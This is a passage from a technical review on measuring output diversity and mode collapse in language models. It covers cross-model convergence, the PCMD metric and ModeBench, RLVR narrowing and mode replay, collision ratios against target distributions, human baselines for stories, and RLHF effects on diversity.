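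Another problem could make the residual too small. Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of reply pairs, but they seem to have computed it from the average similarity for each prompt, as they did for ordinary sampling. The average similarity of different-idea pairs exceeds 0.8 on 22% of prompts with clustering and on 7% (one prompt in 15) with labels. The excess is larger when 61.2% is compared with these figures.

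Researchers still use the average similarity. For example, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) applies it to the same 100 prompts to compare stages of post-training.

### How different the models are from one another

The claim that models converge on each other has even less of a baseline. The 50 most similar replies to a prompt come from about eight models. That count would be 1 if one model wrote all 50, and the rarefaction formula gives an expected count of 21.9 if the 50 were drawn at random from all 1,250 replies. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

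When every model contributes the same number of replies, Rao's entropy is exactly the sum of the variety within models and the variety between them, so the two can be compared directly. Across the 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.191 within models and 0.341 for all models' replies pooled together. The difference of 0.150, or 44% of the total, is the variance between the models' average embeddings. These figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between replies from different models, compared with 0.81 between replies from the same model.

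*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* reports a comparable gap, with a similarity of 0.857 between replies from the same model and 0.750 between replies from different models. A user would therefore usually get more variety by switching models than by asking the same one again. This weakens the suggestion that convergence between models is a more serious problem than repetition within one model.

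The formula 1/(1 − Q) converts the metaphor figures into effective numbers of 1.24 within models and 1.52 in the pool. The ratio of the two is 1.23, and it could reach 15 only if outputs from different models had zero similarity. This ratio makes the 15 models look much more like a hivemind than the 44% figure does, but embeddings rarely give two metaphors on the same topic a similarity near 0, so even models with entirely different ideas would score far below 15.

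### Raising diversity with a prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the conclusion that the remedy must come from training. They argue that min-p's failure is weak evidence for it, because a reanalysis of the human ratings its developers collected found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. Even if min-p usually worked, its failure here would not be evidence about other methods that need no retraining.

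They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on all 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five raised average diversity within models and in the pool, by every embedding measure they used. Longer replies can't explain the gain, since the poet prompt produced replies about 26% shorter than the original prompt did.

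The size of the gain depends on the measure. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of the pool rose 175%, from 43.7 to 120.2. Rao's entropy rose from 0.341 to 0.443, which corresponds to an 18% rise in the effective number, from 1.52 to 1.80. Much of the rise in effective rank could come from wording, as the invented example shows.

The labelled ideas changed less clearly. Among replies that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the change was not statistically significant. The test counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 replies expressed it, so it would miss a set of new ideas that each appeared once or twice. The share of replies that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to around 40%. These replies could contain new metaphors or just be hard to classify. Nobody measured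 whether the metaphors were still good.

### The missing human comparison

The question remains open mainly because neither Jiang's team nor Schaeffer's compared models with people answering the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does so may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers to three prompts through crowdsourcing, but discarded them because it suspected that language models had written most of them.

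*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. Model replies were more alike than human replies in every language, and the difference was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 model-language combinations. Most pairs of models were also more alike than people were. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study of creativity tests by Wenger and Kenett that reached the same conclusion after controlling for the structure of the answers.

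These results make it less likely that the shared prompt explains all of the similarity, though the multilingual study uses embeddings, which can't easily separate shared ideas from shared style. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.72 between different models' ratings of emotions, and 0.47 between models' ratings and people's. Models therefore agreed with each other more than with people, but we would need the correlation among people to tell whether models agree with each other more than people do.

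Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the reanalysis, but they acknowledge in their paper that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify how the replies vary, and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation. They also write that some convergence between models is statistically expected, but don't estimate how much.

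## Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

Suppose a model answers "56" to 7 × 8 half the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong numbers. If training makes it answer 56 every time, its richness falls from 11 to 1, but only wrong answers are lost. If training instead reduces the number of proofs a model gives for a theorem from four to one, richness also falls, and the lost proofs could matter. A diversity score computed over all outputs can't distinguish the two cases. Errors can even improve some scores, as the shuffled sentences of Zhang and colleagues did with self-BLEU.

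### Two ways to leave out errors

Let P be a model's accuracy on a problem, and let q be the fraction of its correct answers that use a particular solution. That solution makes up a fraction Pq of all outputs.

One approach is to draw a fixed number of samples, discard those that fail a quality check, and count the different solutions that remain. With K samples, the expected count is

distinct@K = Σ[1 − (1 − Pq)^K],

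where the sum runs over all solutions. Wrong answers use up samples, so the count rises with accuracy even if the model's preferences among solutions stay the same. GroupEval's diversity score works in a similar way, because it keeps invalid texts in the denominator.

The other approach is to ignore wrong answers and measure how the correct ones are spread. PCMD, short for pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the Gini-Simpson index of the shares q:

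PCMD = 1 − Σq².

PCMD is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions, and 1/(1 − PCMD) converts it into an effective number of solutions. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same training.

### Programs that run

In experiments that Karouzos and colleagues cite, researchers measured diversity of meaning in model-written computer programs without using a judge model. They wrote 108 open-ended prompts. Each described an input, such as a whole number representing some quantity, and asked for a function that takes it, but let the model choose the function's purpose. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt.

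A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on every test input, even if their code differed. The score, called effective semantic diversity, was the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32.

The researchers compared Llama base models with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. They reported differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations; 0.8 is considered large. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored 1.29 higher than base models on effective semantic diversity, but 2.29 lower on an embedding measure that ignored validity. Their code was also less varied in structure than code from models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Measuring only form or embeddings would therefore have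 shown a loss of diversity, even though these models produced more kinds of working programs.

When the researchers compared only valid programs, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning repeated the same behaviour more often than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Their total number of different behaviours was still higher because they produced many more valid programs. Karouzos and colleagues summarize the work as showing that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs. That is true of the count over all 32 samples, but these models were less diverse in the comparison restricted to valid programs.

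The quality bar in these experiments was low. A function that always returns zero would count as valid because it runs without errors, and a hundred functions that return different constants would count as a hundred behaviours. The researchers also tested creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, using a judge model to rate quality and similarity, and found broadly similar results. Those results depend on the judge's ratings and on the threshold for acceptable quality.

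### ModeBench

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* introduced PCMD together with ModeBench, a benchmark of problems that have several correct solutions. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it uses. There are five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model must produce | What makes two answers the same | Average solutions per problem, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
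| Graph colouring | Colours for blank points, with no line joining two points of one colour | Same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A sum that uses each given number once and reaches a target | Same calculation, ignoring the order of added or multiplied terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers | Same four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | A series of operations that solves an equation | Same intermediate equations | 5 |
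| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that can meet nutritional limits | Same ingredients | 18 |

In one Countdown problem, the model must make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 are correct and count as different solutions. Each task has five difficulty levels, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level.

The Princeton researchers who built ModeBench trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three RLVR methods. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and 22 afterwards.

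They also split distinct@8 into pass@8, which is the chance of at least one correct answer in eight, and the expected number of further solutions. After training with two of the methods, the number of further solutions was 42 to 72% lower in the models with one and three billion parameters, and 98 to 99% lower in a model with half a billion. In some cases distinct@8 rose anyway, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of further solutions.

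The figures for the smallest model partly reflect training that went badly. With RLVR methods of this kind, a model learns only when a group of replies to one problem contains both right and wrong answers, and with one of these methods only 1.5% of the smallest model's Python groups had both. The tasks also asked for answers without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether models that reason at length lose solutions at the same rate.

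Diversity falls similarly on ordinary mathematics problems. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of correct replies from a Qwen2.5 model on six mathematics benchmarks, using only problems with at least two correct replies. After training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR method, diversity was lower on all six benchmarks by all three measures, including EAD and an embedding measure. How much of a loss of diversity remains among correct answers also depends on the task, as Karouzos and colleagues found for Olmo 3.

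### Eight samples before and after training

An invented example shows how both sets of results can be right. Before training, a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and uses four solutions equally often. After training, it is always correct, but it uses one solution 85% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples | 94% | 100% |
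| Expected different solutions in eight samples | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Expected different solutions in eight correct answers | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Chance that two samples are both correct and different | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Effective number of solutions | 4 | 1.37 |

After training, eight samples contain slightly more distinct solutions on average, even though the correct answers are far more concentrated, because the gain from higher accuracy slightly exceeds the loss from concentration. If accuracy had risen to 100% and the four solutions had stayed equally common, eight samples would have contained 3.60 distinct solutions on average. Concentration on one solution reduces this to 2.01.

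The chance that two samples are both correct and different equals P² × PCMD. Because the accuracy P is squared, its rise from 0.3 to 1 multiplies P² by 11, which more than offsets the fall in PCMD of almost two thirds.

The model ranking under distinct@K also depends on K. With one sample, the trained model scores higher because it is always right. From 11 samples on, the untrained model finds more distinct solutions, and with 32 it averages 3.67 against the trained model's 3.42. About ten of the untrained model's 32 answers are correct, which is enough to show most of its four solutions, while the trained model still mostly repeats its most common one. A report that diversity among correct answers rose therefore needs to state the number of samples.

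Distinct@K suits someone who can draw only a fixed number of answers and can discard the bad ones, such as a chemist who can test 50 candidate molecules. They care how many different working candidates they will get, and a wrong answer wastes a draw just as a repeated one does. K should match the number of answers they will draw.

PCMD is better for testing whether training narrowed a model's choice among correct answers, which is closer to what people usually mean by mode collapse. It also suits cases where accuracy is already near 100%. It doesn't measure how useful a model is, because a model that is right once in a hundred tries can have a higher PCMD than one that is always right.

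A third option is to remove the errors and then apply rarefaction, comparing the expected number of distinct solutions among equal numbers of correct answers. In the example, eight correct answers contain on average 3.60 distinct solutions before training and 2.01 after it. Getting eight correct answers from the untrained model takes about 27 samples, but this comparison, by design, excludes the extra sampling that errors make necessary.

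### Five hundred draws from a frontier model

ModeBench also tests seven large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They answered 99% of the questions on Levels 1 to 3 correctly, but their average PCMD was only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. On the Level 3 graph problems, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring.

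The researchers drew 512 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems to see whether more samples would reveal more solutions. The table gives the average number of different correct solutions.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.72 | About 6 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | At least 5 |
| Python | 3.75 | 1.44 | 1.34 | About 222, 336 and 355 |

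PantryPlan had more variety, with 4.9 to 6.9 solutions out of about 16 or 17. Doubling the draws from 256 to 512 added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions on PantryPlan, but almost none on the harder MathIR problems. A solution that never appears in 512 draws probably makes up less than about 0.6% of the model's outputs, so for most purposes the model doesn't produce it.

The Python figures are the least worrying, although they look the most dramatic. The task is to find any divisor of each number, and a programmer who has one working function has little use for 354 others. The count also depends on the grouping rule. A coarser rule treats a divisor and its partner as the same, so 2 and 9 count as one answer for 18. Under this rule, most or all of the diversity that one training method had preserved in Python with the benchmark's usual prompts disappeared. The smaller counts for graph colouring and MathIR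 are better evidence of narrowing, because losing a few solutions there removes most of the choice.

Some of the concentration comes from the prompt. The MathIR instructions included guidance on the order of operations. When the researchers removed it, GPT-5.6 Sol went from about one solution per eight correct answers to nearly twice that without retraining, a gain of about 0.87 at both Level 2 and Level 3. GPT-5.4 gained 0.79 at Level 2 and 0.20 at Level 3. Mixing models also increased variety. For all 21 pairs of models, four answers from each contained more solutions than the average for eight answers from either one alone.

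The comparison didn't include base versions of these large models, so although their low scores show that their outputs are concentrated, they can't show that post-training caused it.

### Why RLVR narrows, and mode replay

In RLVR, every correct answer earns the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the training objective as the total probability of correct answers, averaged over problems. In the notation above, this is the average of P, which doesn't depend on the shares q. A model that always gives the same correct solution therefore scores as well as one that spreads its answers over ten correct solutions.

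The shares become more uneven because of how the model learns from its own samples, not because of this indifference alone. If one solution has a share of 85% and another 5%, a group of 16 correct replies will contain, on average, about 14 of the first and fewer than one of the second. Training reinforces the solutions in the group, so the common one is reinforced more and appears even more often next time. ModeBench's developers analysed a simplified model in which each solution has its own adjustable score. If one correct solution starts ahead of the others, its share of the correct answers approaches 100%. As a rare solution's probability goes to zero, so does the average size of the updates to its score, which makes it hard for that solution to recover.

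Mode replay, the remedy they propose, works as follows:

1. When the model first finds a particular solution to a training problem, the software stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem.
2. At each training step, the software picks one problem that has stored solutions.
3. It raises the probability of all the stored solutions to that problem, giving each equal weight however often the model found it.

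The model thus keeps training on rare solutions even when they no longer appear in new samples. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding replay to a variant of GRPO raised pass@8 by 28 percentage points and PCMD by 0.13, compared with the same training without replay. Adding it to MaxRL, a method that gives more weight to correct answers when they are scarce, raised pass@8 by 15 points and PCMD by 0.09.

Balancing the solutions accounts for only part of the benefit. A version of replay that stored only one solution per problem achieved 58% of the gain in PCMD on the smallest model, apparently because replaying any past success helps to stabilize training. Replay also can't add a solution the model never finds.

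The researchers also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They took four correct answers, removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the four still worked. With replay added to the GRPO variant, the chance that at least one did was 20 percentage points higher for graph colouring and 10 for PantryPlan. It hardly changed for MathIR.

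### When few answers are correct

PCMD can only be computed for a problem with at least two correct answers. If all problems are equally difficult and each is sampled eight times, a model that is right 30% of the time gets at least two correct answers on 74% of problems, but a model that is right 5% of the time does so on only 6%. When a problem has exactly two correct answers, its estimate can only be 0 or 1, so it takes many problems to get a reliable mean.

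A larger difficulty is that weak and strong models qualify on different problems. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, with a PCMD of 0.6, and half are hard, with a PCMD of 0.2. A weak model that qualifies only on the easy half scores 0.6. If training lets it qualify on the hard half too, its score falls to 0.4, although its diversity hasn't changed on any problem. If the hard problems had the higher PCMD, the same training would appear to increase diversity.

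This affects ModeBench's comparison between large and small models. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had an average PCMD of 0.570, compared with 0.232 for the large models, but it answered only 27% of its prompts correctly. Its average covers only the problems it could solve at least twice, while the large models' average covers nearly all the problems, so the gap may be real but its size is uncertain.

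The evidence that PCMD fell during training is stronger. In a separate test, the researchers drew 64 new replies per problem on graph colouring and PantryPlan, and compared only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. With the GRPO variant, PCMD fell for all three model sizes on both tasks, and in all 30 training runs.

A conditional measure such as PCMD is undefined when a model gives no correct answers. After MaxRL training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got none of its 4,096 MathIR answers right, so it had no PCMD. Claude Opus 5 refused all 1,024 requests on the Level 3 Python task, so it had no PCMD there either. An average over the remaining tasks would omit both failures, so reports should always give PCMD alongside accuracy and the number of problems it covers.

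A low PCMD can also come from mistakes rather than from a narrow choice of methods. Suppose a model tries two methods equally often, but carries out one correctly 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its correct answers then split 90 to 10, and its PCMD is 0.18. If it learned to carry out both perfectly, its PCMD would rise to 0.5 with no change in what it tries. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates the two causes by measuring how often a model starts each method on its own, then supplying the first step and checking whether the model can finish.

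## How much diversity a model should show

The same measured diversity can be correct on one prompt and a fault on another. If a thousand people ask a model for the capital of Australia, they should all get the same answer, so the right effective number of answers is 1. For a fair coin flip, it is 2. If the model stands in for a group of voters in a survey, it should match the effective number of answers from the group itself, which may be 1.2 for one question and 4 for another. For a request to tell a story, there is no agreed number. A model can also produce more variety than the reference distribution has, a fault called over-dispersion, which is the opposite of mode collapse.

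### Targets for different tasks

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts into eight kinds and states what should count as a difference in each.

| Task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None wanted |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
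| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open-ended design problem | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | Another strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Another genre, theme or structure |
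| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

In a test of these definitions, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies as the same or different. Half saw the definition for the task and half did not, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Judge models given the definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the people who hadn't seen them, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each of seven tasks, and it left out mathematics.

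Jain and colleagues drew five replies per prompt. When a prompt just asked for different or diverse replies, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer. Instructions written for each kind of task kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single answer on these questions, and still increased variety in stories and advice. These instructions only work if the model recognizes the kind of task, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the open-weight models about half the time.

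How much diversity appeared to reduce quality also depended on the measures. GPT-4o's more varied replies were clearly worse when diversity was measured by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, but the loss of quality was negligible when both measures were task-specific. However, the instructions specified exactly the differences that the judges counted, which favours the method.

The framework sets out which differences matter but not how many there should be. Outside the first task, it treats five different replies out of five as ideal. Five rolls of a fair die show 3.6 different faces on average, and all five differ just 9% of the time. Five different numbers make a good list of options, but a model that always gave five different numbers when simulating five separate rolls would be over-dispersed.

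### The collision ratio

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with an explicit target distribution. If the target has shares p and the model has shares m, their collision ratio is

R = Σm² / Σp².

The ratio of the model's collision probability to the target's equals the target's effective number of order 2 divided by the model's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as it should. Ratios above 1 indicate mode collapse, and ratios below 1 indicate over-dispersion.

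Suppose 50% of a population gives one answer to a survey question, 30% a second and 20% a third. The table compares three invented models with this target distribution. The last column gives total variation distance, the share of a model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match the target.

| Shares | Collision probability | Effective number | R | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
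| Target: 50/30/20 | 0.380 | 2.63 | 1 | 0 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.665 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| 20/30/50 | 0.380 | 2.63 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

The model with shares of 20/30/50 reverses the population's preferences, yet its collision ratio is 1, the ideal value. It is as far from the target as the collapsed model. Two distributions can be equally diverse without being the same, so a collision ratio needs to be paired with a measure of distance from the target.

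R can't exceed the target's effective number, so it is at most 2 for a coin flip. For a question with one correct answer it is at most 1, so R can show over-dispersion on such questions but never collapse. A model that always gives the same answer to such a question scores 1, even if that answer is wrong.

For long outputs, which almost never match exactly, Skobelev and colleagues replace the chance of a match with the average similarity between two outputs.

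### Why fine-tuning can err in either direction

Some researchers see low diversity as an inherent limitation of language models. Skobelev and colleagues tested this for supervised fine-tuning on examples drawn from the target itself. Suppose one fine-tunes many copies of a model, each on its own sample. Let b be the bias for each type, meaning its average share across the copies minus its share in the target. Then

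average of Σm² − Σp² = variance + Σb² + 2Σpb,

where the variance is how much each type's share differs between copies, added up over types. The formula follows because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and (p + b)² = p² + b² + 2pb. Dividing both sides by Σp² gives the average of R minus 1.

The variance and the squared bias are never negative, so they can only raise the collision probability, which means more collapse. Suppose each copy learns from four flips of a fair coin and reproduces their frequencies. The copies are right on average, but one that got three heads will favour heads. Their average collision probability is 0.625 instead of 0.5, so R is 1.25.

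The last term, which measures alignment between the target and the bias, can be positive or negative, and it is negative when a model gives common answers too little probability. If the target is 90/10 and every copy ends up at 70/30, the squared bias is 0.08 and the alignment term is −0.32. The collision probability is then 0.24 too low, and R is 0.71. A model that starts out spreading probability too evenly and has not finished learning can therefore be over-dispersed.

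Skobelev and colleagues measured the three terms in two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. For each language they trained 100 small networks at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the networks started from random weights, and they were over-dispersed on the smallest samples and collapsed on most of the larger ones. In the other, the networks had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their average R was 4.53, mainly because the networks differed so much from one another. The languages and network sizes also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

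### A bound on the error

The paper also proves that

|Σm² − Σp²| ≤ √KL, where KL = Σp ln(p/m).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the model, is the amount by which the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes exceeds its lowest possible value. The proof has three steps:

1. A collision probability is the average, over pairs of outputs, of a quantity that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two such averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs.
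2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence between the distributions of pairs.
3. The divergence for pairs of independent outputs is twice the divergence for single outputs, so the factors of 2 cancel.

For the model with shares of 80/15/5, KL is 0.250, so the bound is 0.50, and the gap is 0.285. For the reversed model, the bound is 0.52 and the gap is 0. A model close enough to the target must have about the right diversity, but the converse does not hold, as the reversed model shows.

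The bound is of little use for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and a bound of 1 rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The result also assumes that training aims at the target distribution. Preference optimization aims at a distribution that favours highly rated replies, so more data won't necessarily bring the model to the target's diversity. Skobelev and colleagues did not test preference optimization.

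### Surveys and code

In the survey experiment, four instruction-tuned models with up to four billion parameters answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, then asked for one of the listed answers. Skobelev and colleagues took the probability of each answer directly from the model. They compared the model's collision probability with the share of pairs of real respondents from the same demographic group who gave the same answer. They used only groups with at least 60 answers to the question. The table gives median ratios before fine-tuning.

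| Model | GSS | ANES | WVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| gemma-3-4b | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Three of the four models were clearly collapsed, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio looks almost perfect, but its typical total variation distance from the respondents' answers was at least 0.32 on every survey. Like the invented model with reversed preferences, it had about the right amount of disagreement but distributed its answers differently from the respondents.

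Fine-tuning on real answers brought every median to within 10% of 1 after roughly 3,000 examples. With the full training sets of 1.5 to 4.7 million answers, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02, and the typical distance had fallen to between 0.06 and 0.11. However, small training sets could move a median away from 1. On the GSS, Qwen3.5-2B's median rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. Ratios stayed close to 1 against respondents left out of the training data, but the models were trained on the same questions they later answered, so the experiment can't show whether they would have the right diversity on new questions.

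The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Skobelev and colleagues turned the programs into trees that represent their structure, and based similarity on the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another. On problems they could compare before and after training, the median ratios moved as follows:

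| Model | R before | R after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| gemma-3-4b | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |

Both Qwen models started out over-dispersed, and training moved them towards 1 from below. However, the human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from programs that didn't solve the problem.

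### People as the reference for stories

A story prompt has no list of answers with known shares, but a sample of human stories can serve as the target. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared about 4,400 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction from the site AO3 with stories from five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The stories in both sets were 200 to 250 words long.

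They turned every text into an embedding and counted a human text as reached if any model text lay within a set radius of it. The radius was the median distance from a human text to its 15th nearest human neighbour. They call the fraction of human texts reached "coverage", although it is unrelated to the sample coverage of Turing and Good. A second score is the fraction of model texts within the same radius of any human text.

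Yang and colleagues held back a second sample of human stories as a benchmark, because even that sample would not cover every story in the first. They also ran the test on two standard creativity tasks: thinking of uses for a rope and naming ten unrelated words.

| Task | Human texts reached by models | Reached by other people | Model texts near a human text | Other people's texts near one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
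| Fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |

The models' stories reached roughly half as many of the fan stories as an equal number of human stories did. The gap was widest for unusual texts, those far from most others. When the output of several models was pooled, each added model brought a smaller gain, and the pool still reached fewer texts than the human sample did.

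Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased the fraction of rope uses the models reached from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered the fraction of their answers near a human one from 0.97 to 0.92. Yang and colleagues suggest that answers outside the human region are arguably less useful, but 10% of the answers in the second human sample also fell outside it. The right fraction of model answers near a human one is therefore about 0.90 rather than 1, and on average the models were still too conventional at temperature 1.

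For one model, Yang and colleagues compared the 1,085 human passages it reached with the 915 it missed. The reached passages named familiar characters and places more often and contained more dialogue, while the missed passages more often had sentence fragments and characters from outside the series. Raters found clearly similar events in only 32% of the matched pairs of human and model passages, so reaching a passage did not mean telling the same story.

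The size of the gap is uncertain. The models reached 36% as many fan stories as people did with a smaller radius, and 70% with a larger one. The fans also chose what to write for their own community, while every model received the same one-line request, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the request. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories people had written for the same prompts on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were still consistently more alike than the human ones, so the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

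A human sample also has to match the model's role. Thousands of stories by different fans are bound to vary more than thousands by one fan. A sample from many writers is the right comparison if one model's stories replace theirs, but it is too demanding for a model helping a single author keep a consistent style. It can sometimes be useful for a model to exceed human diversity, although Estève and colleagues found that some NLP papers treat it as a ceiling. For example, someone looking for new uses for a rope may want ideas that no person in the sample had.

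### Is more diversity always better?

Yang and colleagues write that broader coverage is not automatically desirable, and ecologists have long known that more species can be a bad sign in some habitats. Peat bogs naturally have few species, but those species are highly specialized. *Plant–moth community relationships at the degraded urban peat‐bog in Central Europe* describes a damaged Polish bog with a great variety of moths but almost none of the typical bog species, and concludes that high diversity there "points at substantial degradation". In *Caddisflies (Trichoptera) of Protected Calcareous Fen Habitats*, drained fens had twice as many caddisfly species as natural ones. Similarly, extra answers to a factual question show that something has gone wrong.

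Ecologists disagree about whether to count species that people have introduced. Schlaepfer (2018), in *Do non-native species contribute to biodiversity?*, argued that biodiversity indices should include them, since they make up half or more of the species in some cities and on some islands and can benefit people. Counting them as equivalent to native species raises the Biodiversity Intactness Index by 10%. Pauchard, Meyerson and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity assessments*, replied that some introduced species drive others to extinction, so a combined count could improve because of species that were destroying native life. Both sides want full inventories of native and non-native species. The equivalent for language models is to record all output types but report valid and invalid ones separately.

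Conservationists also have to choose a baseline for judging a habitat. In *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems*, McNellie, Oliver and colleagues (2020) describe four historical baselines: the habitat's state before humans arrived, its state under Indigenous management, its state before industry and intensive land use, and a reconstruction from the least disturbed sites that remain. They object that historical states are often impossible to measure, almost always impossible to falsify and sometimes impossible to restore, so they propose comparing a site with the best existing examples of the same ecosystem.

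A base model is a historical baseline for its tuned version, and researchers can still sample it if the developer has released it. Its diversity may not be a good target, though, because part of that diversity consists of mistakes. Human writing untouched by language models is becoming harder to collect, as Schaeffer's team found when it had to discard its crowdsourced answers. Applied to language models, McNellie's proposal would mean comparing a model with the most diverse models of similar quality. That target is measurable and attainable, but the comparison would not detect any loss of diversity that all current models share.

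Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, argue that such disputes will never end, because every measure of diversity involves a value judgement. They regard even the choice of a Hill number's order q as a value judgement rather than a scientific decision. The choice of q matters less when there is an explicit target, because a model that matches the target's shares has the right diversity at every order. The value judgement is then in choosing the target. For example, a model that simulates survey respondents should reproduce the share of people who hold a false belief, but an assistant that answers the same survey question for a user should not.

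## What happens to diversity during alignment training

In an early and widely cited study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on 64,000 human choices between summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1.

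They scored the summaries with EAD, embedding dispersion and a measure based on natural language inference (NLI). In the NLI measure, a classifier judges whether sentences from different replies entail or contradict each other. More contradiction and less entailment give a higher score.

Measured by EAD and dispersion, per-input diversity (the average diversity of 16 summaries of the same post) was much lower after RLHF, while across-input diversity (measured on one summary from each post) was only slightly lower. The NLI score showed no meaningful difference in either case. Kirk and colleagues also applied the measures to models trained to follow general instructions, the task closest to an assistant's everyday work, and found no meaningful difference, so the study's evidence for a loss of diversity comes only from summaries. They suspect that the measures work better on short replies and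 that the longer replies of RLHF models confound the comparison.

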